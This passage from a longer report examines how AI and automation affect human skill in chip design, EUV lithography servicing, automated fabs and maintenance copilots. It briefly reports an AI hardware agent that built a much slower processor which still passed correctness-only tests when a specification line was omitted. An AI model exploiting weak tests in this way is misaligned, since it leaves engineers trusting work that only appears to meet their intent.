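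Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip's congestion and density settings may need adjusting for older manufacturing processes. Below 10 nanometers, fabs often have to print a layer in several passes, and wiring gets congested at lower densities. The network can't make that adjustment by training longer on the wrong score. When a design moves to a new process, an engineer has to know what the score approximates and why the new process changes it.

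Much of what experts know about chip layout is tacit. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) find that learned placement methods often fall short of experts because experts weigh things that are hard to put into a formula, such as avoiding awkward notches and wasted gaps between blocks. To learn these preferences from examples, they collected 50 layouts made with an expert's help for each of two designs, broke each layout into a series of moves, and trained a model to score the expert's moves above random ones. One version picked the expert's move almost every time on the designs it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped considerably on a very different chip.

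This supports Ajeya Cotra's prediction that companies will train AI on workers' know-how, even when the workers can't explain it. But the model learns the experts' choices without their reasons, and people still have to make the first good layouts for a chip unlike earlier ones.

### Radio chips that people can't read

Engineers understand some AI-designed radio-frequency chips even less. These chips send and receive wireless signals, and at high frequencies the shape of the metal determines how a signal behaves. Designers normally start from a small set of familiar shapes and adjust them, a skill that takes years to learn.

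Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), a Princeton-led team, trained a neural network to predict how an arbitrary pattern of metal would respond, and used it to search for patterns with the response they wanted. The search takes minutes. The resulting shapes look random, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said humans can't really understand them, although the shapes can work better than conventional designs. He also warned that the AI produces some faulty designs that people have to correct.

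A digital chip's layout is generated from a netlist, which is generated from code, but a radio structure of this kind has only a target response and a shape. Engineers can check the shape with a full electromagnetic simulation, which may be enough if the simulation is accurate. If the manufactured chip misses the target response, an engineer working with a familiar shape knows which dimension to change. With a random-looking shape, the practical option is to run the search again, which requires the software.

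### The comparison with compilers

Engineers long ago stopped reading much of what their tools produce. Programmers rarely look at the machine code a compiler generates. Mirhoseini and colleagues trace automatic chip placement back to the 1960s, and nobody positions millions of gates by hand. Simulated annealing reaches a layout through a long series of random changes, so there is no more reason behind where it puts a block than behind where AlphaChip does.

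For floorplans this is a good argument. The one real difference is that annealing gives the same layout every time from the same starting settings. Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's training could succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same machine with the same settings. That makes faults in the tool harder to track down, but engineers can check any layout it produces as they would any other.

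The argument is much weaker for hardware code. A compiler starts from a program that a person wrote and can read, and it is supposed to preserve what that program does. An agent starts from a request in English, which leaves a lot open. Krishna and colleagues found that when they left out one line, a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes built a significantly slower processor, which would still pass a test that checks only for correct answers.

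People can at least read Verilog, even when an AI agent wrote it. Engineers can review the code for a small processor, but commercial designs run to millions of lines, and reading them all would use up much of the time the agent saved. Companies will be tempted to rely on the tests instead.

How far engineers can rely on the tests depends on who wrote them. The Spike simulator was a good check on Verkor's processor because it existed before the agent started work. A new AI accelerator with its own instructions has no such simulator until somebody writes one. If the same agent writes both the chip and the simulator, it may misread the specification the same way twice, and the results will match even though both are wrong.

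Krishna and colleagues expect senior engineers to spend less time operating tools and to contribute judgment instead. They also observe that designers often learn to reason about architecture through experience, and for junior engineers much of that experience is operating the tools and fixing slow circuits. Bainbridge described the same problem among control-room operators. Verkor suggests that teams do more of the verification at the start, which might help a little because an engineer who writes the test has to work out what the chip is supposed to do.

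## Servicing the lithography machines that print advanced chips

A fab makes a chip by printing its layout onto silicon, one layer at a time. ASML's EUV machines, which print the finest layers, wear out parts quickly and need frequent adjustment. If nobody could service them, the supply of new AI accelerators would run out.

### How an EUV machine makes light

A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The Rayleigh criterion gives the size of the smallest feature it can print:

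CD = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

*λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* (the numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and *k*₁ accounts for the rest of the process. Older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35. If *k*₁ is 0.3, they print features of about 43 nanometers, while a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and an aperture of 0.33, prints features of about 12 nanometers. Fabs can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer into several exposures, but the exposures have to line up almost perfectly.

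The machine makes its 13.5-nanometer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 molten droplets a second, each thinner than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber. One pulse from a carbon dioxide laser flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers and redirects the light. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the whole light path in a vacuum.

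The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of extreme ultraviolet light, so after ten reflections less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The light source uses 50,000 droplets of tin a second, or a few hundred grams a day, and some of that tin lands on the collector, the mirror that gathers the light. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber turns much of the deposit into a gas, which pumps remove, but the collector still dims over time. If it reflects a tenth less light, a tenth less reaches the wafer, and the machine has to slow down to compensate. Eventually engineers replace the collector. The droplet generator also needs replacing, and the laser's optics degrade under constant pulses.

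Chipmakers keep asking for brighter light sources because these let the machines print faster. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes an EUV machine that prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, and a laboratory demonstration of a 1,000-watt source. Brighter sources will probably make it harder to keep the collector clean.

### From a fault to a working machine

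When the light from a machine fades faster than usual, a service engineer first checks the machine's records of light output, laser power, droplet position and temperature. A dirty collector, a weak laser pulse and a droplet stream that has drifted off target can all have the same effect on the wafer, so the engineer looks for differences in the records that distinguish them. If the records don't show the cause, the engineer can change one setting at a time and see whether the light recovers. Specialists elsewhere can study the same data, and ASML has a second line of support engineers for cases that the first line can't solve.

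Once the engineers know which part to replace, they schedule the repair with the fab and order the part. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers and says it meets more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours. Working in clean-room suits, the engineers shut off the light source, let gas into the vacuum chamber, open it and swap the part. Then they seal the chamber and pump it back down to a vacuum.

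After the swap, the engineers have to realign the laser, droplets and mirror, print test wafers and measure how well one layer lines up with the next. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says in the company's *Financial performance* that at this scale a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have large effects. The fab puts the machine back into production when its test patterns are within tolerance. An engineer can learn the swap from a manual, but knowing which adjustment to try first when the test wafers come out slightly wrong depends much more on having seen similar wafers.

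A stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML. Even at €1,000 a minute, a day's downtime would cost €1.44 million. Fabs therefore have a strong reason to pay for preventive maintenance and to keep beginners from practising on production machines.

### Who does the work

About 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support, including service engineers and specialists who tune machines for particular chips. They look after all the company's products, so the number who can repair an EUV light source must be much smaller. ASML says it has thousands of systems installed and estimates that about 95% of those it sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

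Service is a large business in its own right:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Service and upgrade sales | €6.5 billion | €8.2 billion |
| Share of ASML's total sales | 23.0% | 25.1% |
| Gross margin on service and upgrades | 48% | 51% |
| EUV machines counted in sales | 44 | 48 |

The sales figure overstates the amount of repair work because it includes upgrades. Dassen says that upgrades to machines already in fabs moved a substantial part of 2025's EUV revenue into this category. ASML expected service and upgrade sales to grow again in 2026 as the number of EUV machines rises. It still spends research money on improving availability, the share of time that a machine is ready to print.

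Chipmakers do some of the maintenance themselves. ASML's training centers in the Netherlands and Taiwan teach customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that some customers, including the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, have joint service contracts under which their own staff do part of the routine maintenance. An experienced customer could probably keep a machine running for a while without ASML if it had the parts.

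A fab couldn't easily make the parts itself. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and components, by cost, from other companies, and warns investors that it depends on a few suppliers for key components that nobody else makes. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT supplies the projection optics. Even a fab with perfectly trained engineers would need Zeiss for a new mirror and ASML for corrections to the control software.

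ASML says its machines couldn't print the small features of advanced chips without its control software. Nobody can time 50,000 laser shots a second by hand, so people can't run an EUV machine manually the way a mechanic can start a standby pump from the pump's own panel. For these machines, manual fallback means that people could still find and fix faults with the AI diagnostic tools off, as long as the ordinary control software still ran.

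### AI among the service engineers

ASML's field engineers already use AI. Dassen gives the example of diagnostics that make preventive maintenance more efficient by helping engineers decide which parts need attention and when. ASML has also used other prediction methods for years to plan maintenance around customers' production schedules. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral AI for a stake of about 11%. It expects AI to improve diagnosis further, but hasn't claimed that AI replaces the engineers who work on the machines by hand.

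In its accounts of the technology, ASML doesn't report how often the diagnostics are right or how often engineers overrule them, so it is hard to tell whether the tools are already taking over the part of the job people forget fastest. Dassen says the company measures efficiency as output per person, which gives it a reason to have each engineer cover more machines.

New lithography machines help people keep their diagnostic skills. A diagnostic AI model has few past faults to learn from when a machine is new, so people have to work out many of the early ones. ASML expects its next EUV platform, which has a larger aperture, to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. The skills most at risk are probably those for mature machines, where the software has plenty of past faults to learn from.

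ASML has already lost some of the know-how for one of its older machines, the PAS 5500, for reasons unrelated to AI. Nearly all PAS 5500 systems, which date from the early 1990s, are still in use, making chips for products such as cars and consumer electronics. About ten years ago, ASML started a program to keep them running until at least 2035. Suppliers had stopped supporting some parts, electronics had become obsolete, and experienced engineers were retiring with knowledge that others lacked. ASML's response has included recovering old documentation, redesigning circuits and reverse engineering its own product.

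This is a small, real version of Lee's thought experiment about restarting the fabs from textbooks. Unlike the people in his story, ASML still had other engineers, many of its suppliers and working machines to study, yet it needed a long program. It could face the same problem with EUV machines in the 2040s. In 2025, 52% of ASML's employees had been there for less than five years, partly because the company had grown fast. Only 4.1% left during the year, so ASML has time to pass its knowledge on if newer staff get enough practice.

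### The reported remote shut-off

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Its unnamed sources said that ASML could shut the machines off remotely and had reassured Dutch officials about this. They also said that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risk. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the public evidence for the shut-off is still those sources' account.

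Bloomberg's account of a remote shutdown is plausible, because engineers already need remote access to diagnose faults. But whoever held the fab could block the command by cutting the fab's outside connections, unless the machine also stopped when it lost contact with ASML, which the account leaves unclear. Withdrawing service would take longer to stop the machines, but an occupier couldn't prevent it by disconnecting them.

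### American staff leave Chinese fabs

On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted how "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies) could support advanced chip production in China without a license. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. American toolmakers, including KLA and Lam Research, withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese maker of memory chips.

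Production did not collapse. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, had made on a 7-nanometer process without EUV. Yangtze Memory also survived, and American senators were still concerned enough about it in 2026 to name it in a bill.

The fabs still needed service. ASML's Dutch, Chinese and other non-American engineers could keep working on many machines, and the fabs also had their own staff. A fab can therefore keep running after losing one group of experts if others with the same training remain. The episode provides little evidence about EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China.

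### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. It aims to stop Chinese chipmakers from getting from allied countries what American companies can't sell them. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes the version that a bipartisan group of senators introduced in April 2026. The US government would have 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to negotiate matching controls with allies. If that failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign companies' equipment itself.

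Under that version, ASML would need an American license to repair machines at designated Chinese sites, update their software or provide other technical services, and the government's policy would be to refuse. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, which matter for AI because SMIC uses DUV to make Huawei's AI processors. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's at-risk sales at up to $9 billion, while its service revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The service limits would cost ASML much less than the sales limits, but they would apply to machines that Chinese fabs have already bought.

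The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Dutch aimed to make sure the bill didn't pass.

Congress has moved the other way. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to add the bill to the annual defense package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. Eastland also reports, citing unnamed people, that negotiators softened the service provision, so that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so.

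The change may be smaller than it looks, because the April text already used licenses and amounted to a ban only because its policy was to refuse them. If officials still refuse nearly every application, Chinese fabs will lose their service anyway. If they approve routine repairs, the US will gain a way to threaten a cutoff later.

### How long unserviced machines would last

One estimate in circulation is that the machines would degrade or stop within about 12 to 18 months without ASML's support. Losing that support would probably cause serious trouble eventually, since chipmakers rely on it to limit interruptions and improve the machines' performance. But the estimate depends heavily on what the fab's own staff can do.

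Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has ten essential modules, each with a 10% chance of failing in a year, and that no replacements are available. If technicians can't move modules between machines, each machine stops at its first failure. About 35% would still work after a year (0.9¹⁰) and 21% after 18 months. If technicians can use modules from broken machines to repair others, the fleet shrinks only as fast as it loses each type of module, so 85% would still work after 18 months and 59% after five years. The true figures for this second case would be lower, because real machines differ by model and a module from one may not work well in another without long recalibration. Still, a fab with good technicians could keep machines running years longer than the estimate.

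Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The fabs have also had time since 2022 to stock up on spare parts.

A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein makes the main case that Chinese companies would learn to maintain the machines. He thinks unserviced machines would probably end up with Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own lithography machines, and that the company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. IO+ reports similar warnings from critics of the bill. Dassen made a related argument in October, that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, though ASML has an interest in the question.

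Graphein's point about the staff is the strongest part of this case. Engineers who already live in China know much of what a repairer needs to know, and they would still know it if an American law restricted ASML's services. They would be less help with parts. ASML could reverse engineer old PAS 5500 electronics because it had made the machine, and a newcomer would find it much harder to copy a modern immersion lens. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, but that covers every kind of tool, and many are easier to make than a lithography machine.

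Machines can also get worse without stopping, and this would affect AI chips first. SMIC makes AI chips by exposing the same layer several times, and industry insiders estimate that about 40% are usable, compared with the usual 80%. If alignment drifted a little, that share could fall further while the same machines kept making simpler chips for cars and appliances with little trouble. Predictions of a quick decline may therefore be right about AI chips, even if China copes with simpler ones as others expect.

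A cutoff would probably hurt an EUV fab sooner. An EUV machine's light source uses up parts even in normal operation, and there are fewer machines to strip for parts and fewer people outside ASML who have worked on them. Robots might eventually do some of the maintenance, as they already do for other kinds of chipmaking tools. For now, a fab that makes the newest AI accelerators needs ASML's engineers, or its own engineers trained by them, and a steady supply of parts from companies that can't quickly be replaced.

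## Factories and chip plants that run without workers on the floor

Lights-out operation means running a factory for long periods with no workers on site. Manufacturers have been trying it since the 1980s, and their experience is the best guide to what happens to workers' skills when machines take over a whole factory floor. Chip fabs already move wafers without workers, but people still clean and repair nearly all the machines that process them.

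### Factories that mostly run themselves

FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, has used robots to build robots for decades at its plants near Mount Fuji. Press accounts from the early 2000s describe lines that made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The work suits automation because most of it is repeatedly loading metal parts into machine tools. But cutting tools wear out and metal shavings pile up, so people eventually have to go in. FANUC is also unusual because the engineers who know its robots best are its own staff.

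At Drachten in the Netherlands, Philips makes electric shavers with robot arms that bend tiny wires and slip them into holes. Popular accounts describe 128 robots and nine people, who check quality at the end of the line. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the plant had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in China that did the same work by hand. The figure of nine probably counts only the inspectors. Either way, the arms worked around the clock with people close by, so Drachten was never really a lights-out plant.

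Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024. It says the plant can run day and night without production workers, make about 10 million phones a year and correct some production problems by itself. However, it describes only the "key" processes as fully automatic, so people may still work on the others. Xiaomi also says it wrote the factory's software and designed most of the packaging equipment. If so, it employs many of the people who could repair them.

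In all these factories, people still design the product, program the robots and fix what breaks. They also have to set up the line again for each new model, which is easier for a shaver that changes every few years than for a product that changes monthly.

### Automation that companies took out again

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and robots in the 1980s, partly to catch up with Japanese carmakers. Its showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Early reports describe painting robots that sprayed each other and machines that fitted parts meant for a different model. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1986 that when a big welding machine stopped, the whole line stopped, and workers waited while managers called in the robot supplier's technicians.

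Meanwhile, GM and Toyota ran a joint plant in Fremont, California, with much less automation and many workers GM had laid off. It soon became one of GM's most productive plants. Toyota expected workers to stop the line when they saw a defect and help find the cause, so they kept learning how the line failed.

Tesla later took over the Fremont building and made a similar mistake there. In 2018, when the company was struggling to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that it had automated too much. Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyors and set up another assembly line in a large tent, where people did more of the work by hand. Musk also described a robot that kept failing to pick up fiberglass mats and place them on battery packs. Engineers spent some time working on the robot before they found out that the cars didn't need the mats.

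Tesla could reverse its automation within months because new hires can learn most car assembly jobs in days or weeks. Reversing automated maintenance at a chip plant would be harder because its technicians take much longer to train.

### What runs by itself in a fab

A modern fab keeps its wafers in sealed boxes of 25. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry the boxes from machine to machine and lower them onto loading ports. Fabs were able to automate this because the industry agreed on a standard box and port when it moved to 300-millimeter wafers around 2000, which lets the same vehicle serve machines from any maker. Older fabs often have ceilings too low for the tracks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, a manager at the robot maker Kuka suggests that these fabs use mobile robots on the floor instead.

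Packaging plants were slower to automate. In an older trade article, *Test, Assembly, and Packaging*, Foy and Fritschen estimate that up to half of the processing was manual, with paper forms accompanying each batch. The manual share is probably lower now, especially in the newest plants that package AI accelerators.

Software also decides which box goes where. This is difficult because a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, and some steps go wrong if it waits too long after the previous one. Fabs have used dispatching rules to make these decisions for decades. In its account of a workshop on AI in fabs, the industry association SEMI describes researchers training software by trial and error to find better routes, which have to balance yield, machine use and waiting times. SEMI presents the lights-out factory as a plan, calling it a "concrete, engineering roadmap".

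TSMC is further along. For years, its annual reports have described using AI for scheduling and dispatching, so the AI is in actual use. TSMC doesn't say how much better the AI schedules are than schedules made with ordinary rules, or how often staff override them.

If the transport system failed, workers could push the boxes on carts, since a full box weighs under 10 kilograms. But they would be much worse than the software at choosing among thousands of boxes, so output would probably fall sharply until engineers fixed it.

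Fabs now automate some maintenance decisions too. SEMI lists preventive maintenance decisions and alarm handling as part of "full-auto" operation, and gives differences in human expertise as one of the reasons for adopting it. So part of the purpose is to make companies less dependent on individual experts.

### The white paper on automating maintenance

Preventive maintenance on an etching machine, which carves patterns into the wafer, involves opening a vacuum chamber, cleaning off deposits, replacing worn parts and seals, and testing the machine before production restarts. SEMI published a white paper in April 2026 on getting robots to do this kind of work. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, says that more than 97% of component logistics isn't designed for robots. A robot that could fit a new part would usually still need a person to unpack the part and bring it over.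 Shim's summary doesn't explain what SEMI counted, so it is safest to read the figure as "nearly all".

Shim also reports an average gap of more than eight years between "recognition and actual deployment" of the standards that robots would need. This number is almost certainly a forecast from a survey, not SEMI's measurement of how long fabs took to adopt earlier standards. According to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*, industry groups surveyed 79 company representatives, from firms including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, in July and August 2025. On average, they expected automated maintenance to take 8.23 years to achieve, which would be late 2033. A conference abstract, SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, gives the same number as the time the industry "anticipates" needing for full automation.

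The forecast is fairly rough. About half of the respondents said 10 years, and the others averaged about 6.5. Ten is also a round number people give when they mean a long time. According to *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab* (Shim, 2025), SEMI's Korean office recruited respondents through an open call, which probably attracted people who were already interested in automation. These respondents may have been too optimistic, although they also knew more than most people about the obstacles.

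According to the abstract, 87.3% of respondents, which works out to 69 of the 79, blamed equipment not designed for automation. Machine makers also label and format their data differently, so software that learns to predict faults on one company's machines can't easily use data from another's. The white paper concludes that fabs already have the technology but lack common standards. SEMI writes the industry's standards, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

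Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, told a conference that robots still struggled to put an O-ring (a rubber seal) into a machine or to drive a screw. A human hand can move in 23 independent ways, more than most robot hands can. Robot hands have been improving, but the disagreement is about whether to build better hands or machines that are easier for robots to work on. If a chamber has large clips instead of small screws, a clumsy robot may be able to open it. SEMI's approach of making machines easier to work on would probably suit new designs, but the machines already in fabs, some of which will run for decades, need more dexterous robot hands.

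Redesigning machines for robots could make it easier or harder for people to take over maintenance when the robots fail. A module that slides out in one piece is easier for a person to replace too. But if only a robot's gripper can open a chamber, technicians couldn't service it when the robot failed, however well they understood the machine. SEMI's priorities include both modular designs and robot-ready equipment, and fabs could ask for equipment that people can also open.

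### Maintenance robots in use

Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, has gone furthest in using robots for maintenance. Its robot, Dextro, is an arm on a mobile base that works alongside a technician. It does jobs that need the same precise movement every time, such as tightening the bolts around a vacuum seal. By early 2026, Dextro could work on eight types of Lam machine, up from six a quarter before, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). In October, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said that Dextro and Lam's data-analysis software had helped the company win service contracts with several memory-chip makers, according to Lam Research's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

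The contracts show that customers are paying for the service, but the SEMICON Korea abstract says that automated maintenance is still limited to "isolated pilot projects". Both could be true, because Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in fabs, according to Futurum's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains*, and doesn't say how many of them a robot has serviced. Robots may also be unable to do every job on the eight types of machine they cover.

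Lam still needs people, and added about 1,900 employees in the September quarter, an increase of around 8%, mainly in its factories and field teams. The growth came from installing more machines during a boom, so we can't tell from it whether each machine now needs fewer hours of human work.

Tokyo Electron, Lam's Japanese competitor, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 it expanded its work with Nvidia on AI agents for troubleshooting and on robots that train in a simulation of its machines before working on real ones. Asia Electronics Industry's *TEL Accelerates Fab Automation With NVIDIA AI* describes long-term goals for these tools, such as running equipment with less reliance on specialists, but doesn't report any fab using the new robots. Tokyo Electron also uses AI to find ways to run a chamber longer between cleanings, which would save fabs money and give technicians less practice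 at opening chambers.

Robots can inspect equipment more easily than they can repair it. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can read gauges, check temperatures and detect air leaks. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC has tried mobile robots on inspection rounds in one of its fabs and plans to use them in others. Boston Dynamics says robot inspections give maintenance teams more time for repairs because they spend less time looking for problems. That is a reasonable claim, but technicians also learn what a healthy pump sounds like by walking the floor.

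According to SEMI's workshop account, fab managers spend 40 to 70% of their time dealing with unexpected equipment failures, and unplanned downtime can cost up to $1 million an hour. AI has cut the search for the root cause of some wafer defects from days to hours, according to the same account. But speakers warned that software relying on statistical patterns alone is unreliable for this work, since two readings can move together without one causing the other. A technician who understands the machine can often tell whether one reading could physically cause the other, which is a reason to keep people practising diagnosis even where software does it faster.

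### What TSMC brought to Arizona

TSMC's first advanced fab in the United States is a test of how well a chipmaker can transfer its know-how to another country. In July 2023 the company said that production in Arizona would probably slip from late 2024 to 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, blamed "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" and said the company might send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local staff. AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* cites a report that TSMC sent 500 technicians with hands-on experience, including in installing chipmaking machines.

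TSMC delayed opening its US fab even though it had money and documents and could choose from the same equipment makers as in Taiwan. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, suggests in EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient* that this was because people in only a few places, mostly Taiwan and South Korea, had refined the skill of building fabs over decades. TSMC transferred this tacit knowledge by moving people.

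Staff moved both ways between Taiwan and Arizona. Jefferson Patz, a new engineer with a master's degree, trained for 18 months in Tainan, Taiwan, according to SemiWiki's *What Works in Taiwan Doesn't Always Work in Arizona*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Continues Working Through US Staff Culture Clash* describes another engineer who did his future job at a "mirror plant" in Tainan before starting in Arizona. Almost half of the Arizona staff then came from Taiwan, and TSMC expected to need about 4,500 people in all.

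Union leader Aaron Butler disputed TSMC's explanation. In FTV News' *TSMC under fire for blaming Arizona delays on skills deficit*, he says local workers were fully qualified and TSMC was using the supposed shortage as an excuse to bring in low-paid labor. TSMC was asking the US government for visas at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the shortage. But Liu was talking about people who install chipmaking machines, a specialty that few American construction workers had any chance to learn, so Butler could be right about the building trades but wrong about the installers.

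*TSMC's Arizona Lesson for Manufacturers*, an opinion article in Industry Today, attributes the problem to behavior. It relies on a remark by TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, that a machine that breaks at 1 a.m. gets fixed at 2 a.m. in Taiwan and the next morning in the United States. Willingness to come in at night affects how much a fab produces, but it doesn't explain why TSMC had to send experienced installers or why it trained a new engineer for a year and a half.

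The transfer to Arizona seems to have worked. In January 2025, TSMC told investors that the Arizona fab had started high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, with a yield comparable to Taiwan's. So new people can learn this work in a year or two if they train in a working fab alongside the people who run it. A country that had to restart a fab without a working one to train in or experienced staff to learn from would need much longer.

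### Where the skill goes

Skill that leaves the factory floor mostly seems to go to the equipment maker. GM's managers in the 1980s had to wait for their supplier's technicians, and Lam's new contracts move chip fabs toward the same dependence. Archer calls these contracts "performance-based", which generally means the customer pays for how well the machines run instead of for parts and hours. A fab that pays this way has less reason to keep its own experts. Yet Chinese fabs kept working after American service engineers left in 2022, partly because they still had their own staff.

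Centralizing the work may make a smaller group of specialists more skilled than anyone on the floor used to be. An engineer at Lam who sees data from thousands of chambers can come across more kinds of fault in a year than a fab technician might in a decade. But these specialists can only help a fab that is connected to them and on good terms with their employer, and somebody still has to be in the cleanroom to open the machine.

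Losing a skill often does no harm. Nobody needs to know how to place Tesla's mats, and few people would want to go back to scheduling a fab by hand. The loss is more worrying when a job comes up less often but still needs doing, such as cleaning a chamber that now runs longer between cleanings. Fabs could keep that skill by having technicians do some cleanings without the robot, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for part of each shift. But while demand for AI chips is this strong, each hour of practice on a production machine leaves the fab with fewer wafers to sell.

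## AI assistants for repair technicians

A maintenance copilot is an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses and repair steps while a person does the physical work. Copilots are spreading faster than repair robots. MaintainX, a software vendor, reports in *How three companies are using AI in maintenance* that its customer Cintas has rolled out AI to 900 technicians at 200 sites. Copilots mostly help find faults, so their effect on technicians' skill depends on what fault-finding involves.

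### How a technician finds a fault

In the 1980s and 1990s, US Air Force researchers studied how technicians repaired electronics from F-15 fighters. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) describes troubleshooting as a series of decisions about what to test next, given the time and effort each test takes and how much it is likely to reveal. Technicians make these decisions using their knowledge of how the equipment works and how to carry out each test.

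They also need a mental model of how the machine works. *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* (Parker) describes the one that Air Force technicians used. A test sends a signal from a source, through a routing device and the faulty unit, to a meter. When the test fails, the technician works out which parts the signal passed through and ignores the rest. The manual listed a fix for each failed test, but the fix rarely worked, so technicians had to make their own plan.

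A good troubleshooting plan rules out as many possible faults as it can with each test. If one of 16 parts in a chain is broken, checking them in order takes about eight tests on average. Testing the middle of the chain shows which half contains the fault, and repeating this on the remaining parts finds the broken one in four tests (log₂ 16 = 4). Technicians also consider which parts fail often and which are easy to reach.

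Suppose a pump that moves chilled water around a data center trips its breaker about twenty minutes after every start. A short circuit would trip the breaker at once, so the delay suggests that the motor is drawing slightly too much current. The technician measures the current in the motor's three supply wires and finds all three about a quarter above the motor's rating. A loose connection or damaged winding would normally make the readings unequal. So the breaker is probably working properly, and something is overloading the motor.

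She locks off the power, disconnects the motor from the pump and runs the motor by itself. It runs normally, so the problem is on the pump's side. With the power off again, she turns the pump's shaft by hand. It turns smoothly, whereas a worn bearing would usually make it feel rough. The remaining possibility is the water flow. This kind of pump uses more power when it moves more water, and the flow is well above the design figure. She opens the pump and finds that the impeller, the wheel that pushes the water, is 10% wider than the one on the drawing. Power rises with roughly the cube of the impeller's diameter, so the motor is delivering about a third more power than it should (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). She can partly close a valve to reduce the load until somebody trims the impeller.

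### What a copilot does with the same pump

A technician using a copilot types in the symptom. The software searches the pump's manual and past work orders for relevant passages, reads recent measurements from the control system, and gives both to a language model, which writes an answer. Some copilots work in several rounds. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent for chillers that chooses an analysis, runs it, looks at the result and decides what to do next. It can go through years of work orders and alerts and recommend new work, a task that would otherwise require a data scientist.

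Suppose a pump trips its breaker because a contractor fitted a larger impeller, which makes the motor draw more current. The contractor wrote only "pump overhauled" on the work order, so the AI assistant has no record of the change. It recommends a new bearing because the motor current is high, the manual lists bearings as a common cause, and new bearings fixed two similar pumps that tripped last year. If the bearing were worn, this advice would save the technician several tests. Instead, she spends an afternoon replacing a good bearing, and the pump trips again.

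A better copilot would check whether the pump's vibration had risen, as it usually does when a bearing wears out, and would ask for the test with the motor disconnected. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) uses a simulated appliance to test agents that work this way, choosing one action and one sensor reading per turn. According to the paper, a wrong action can damage the machine and make the repair harder. A copilot like this might trace the fault to the impeller, but the technician would get practice only in taking measurements, not in choosing them.

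### Bad records and wrong steps

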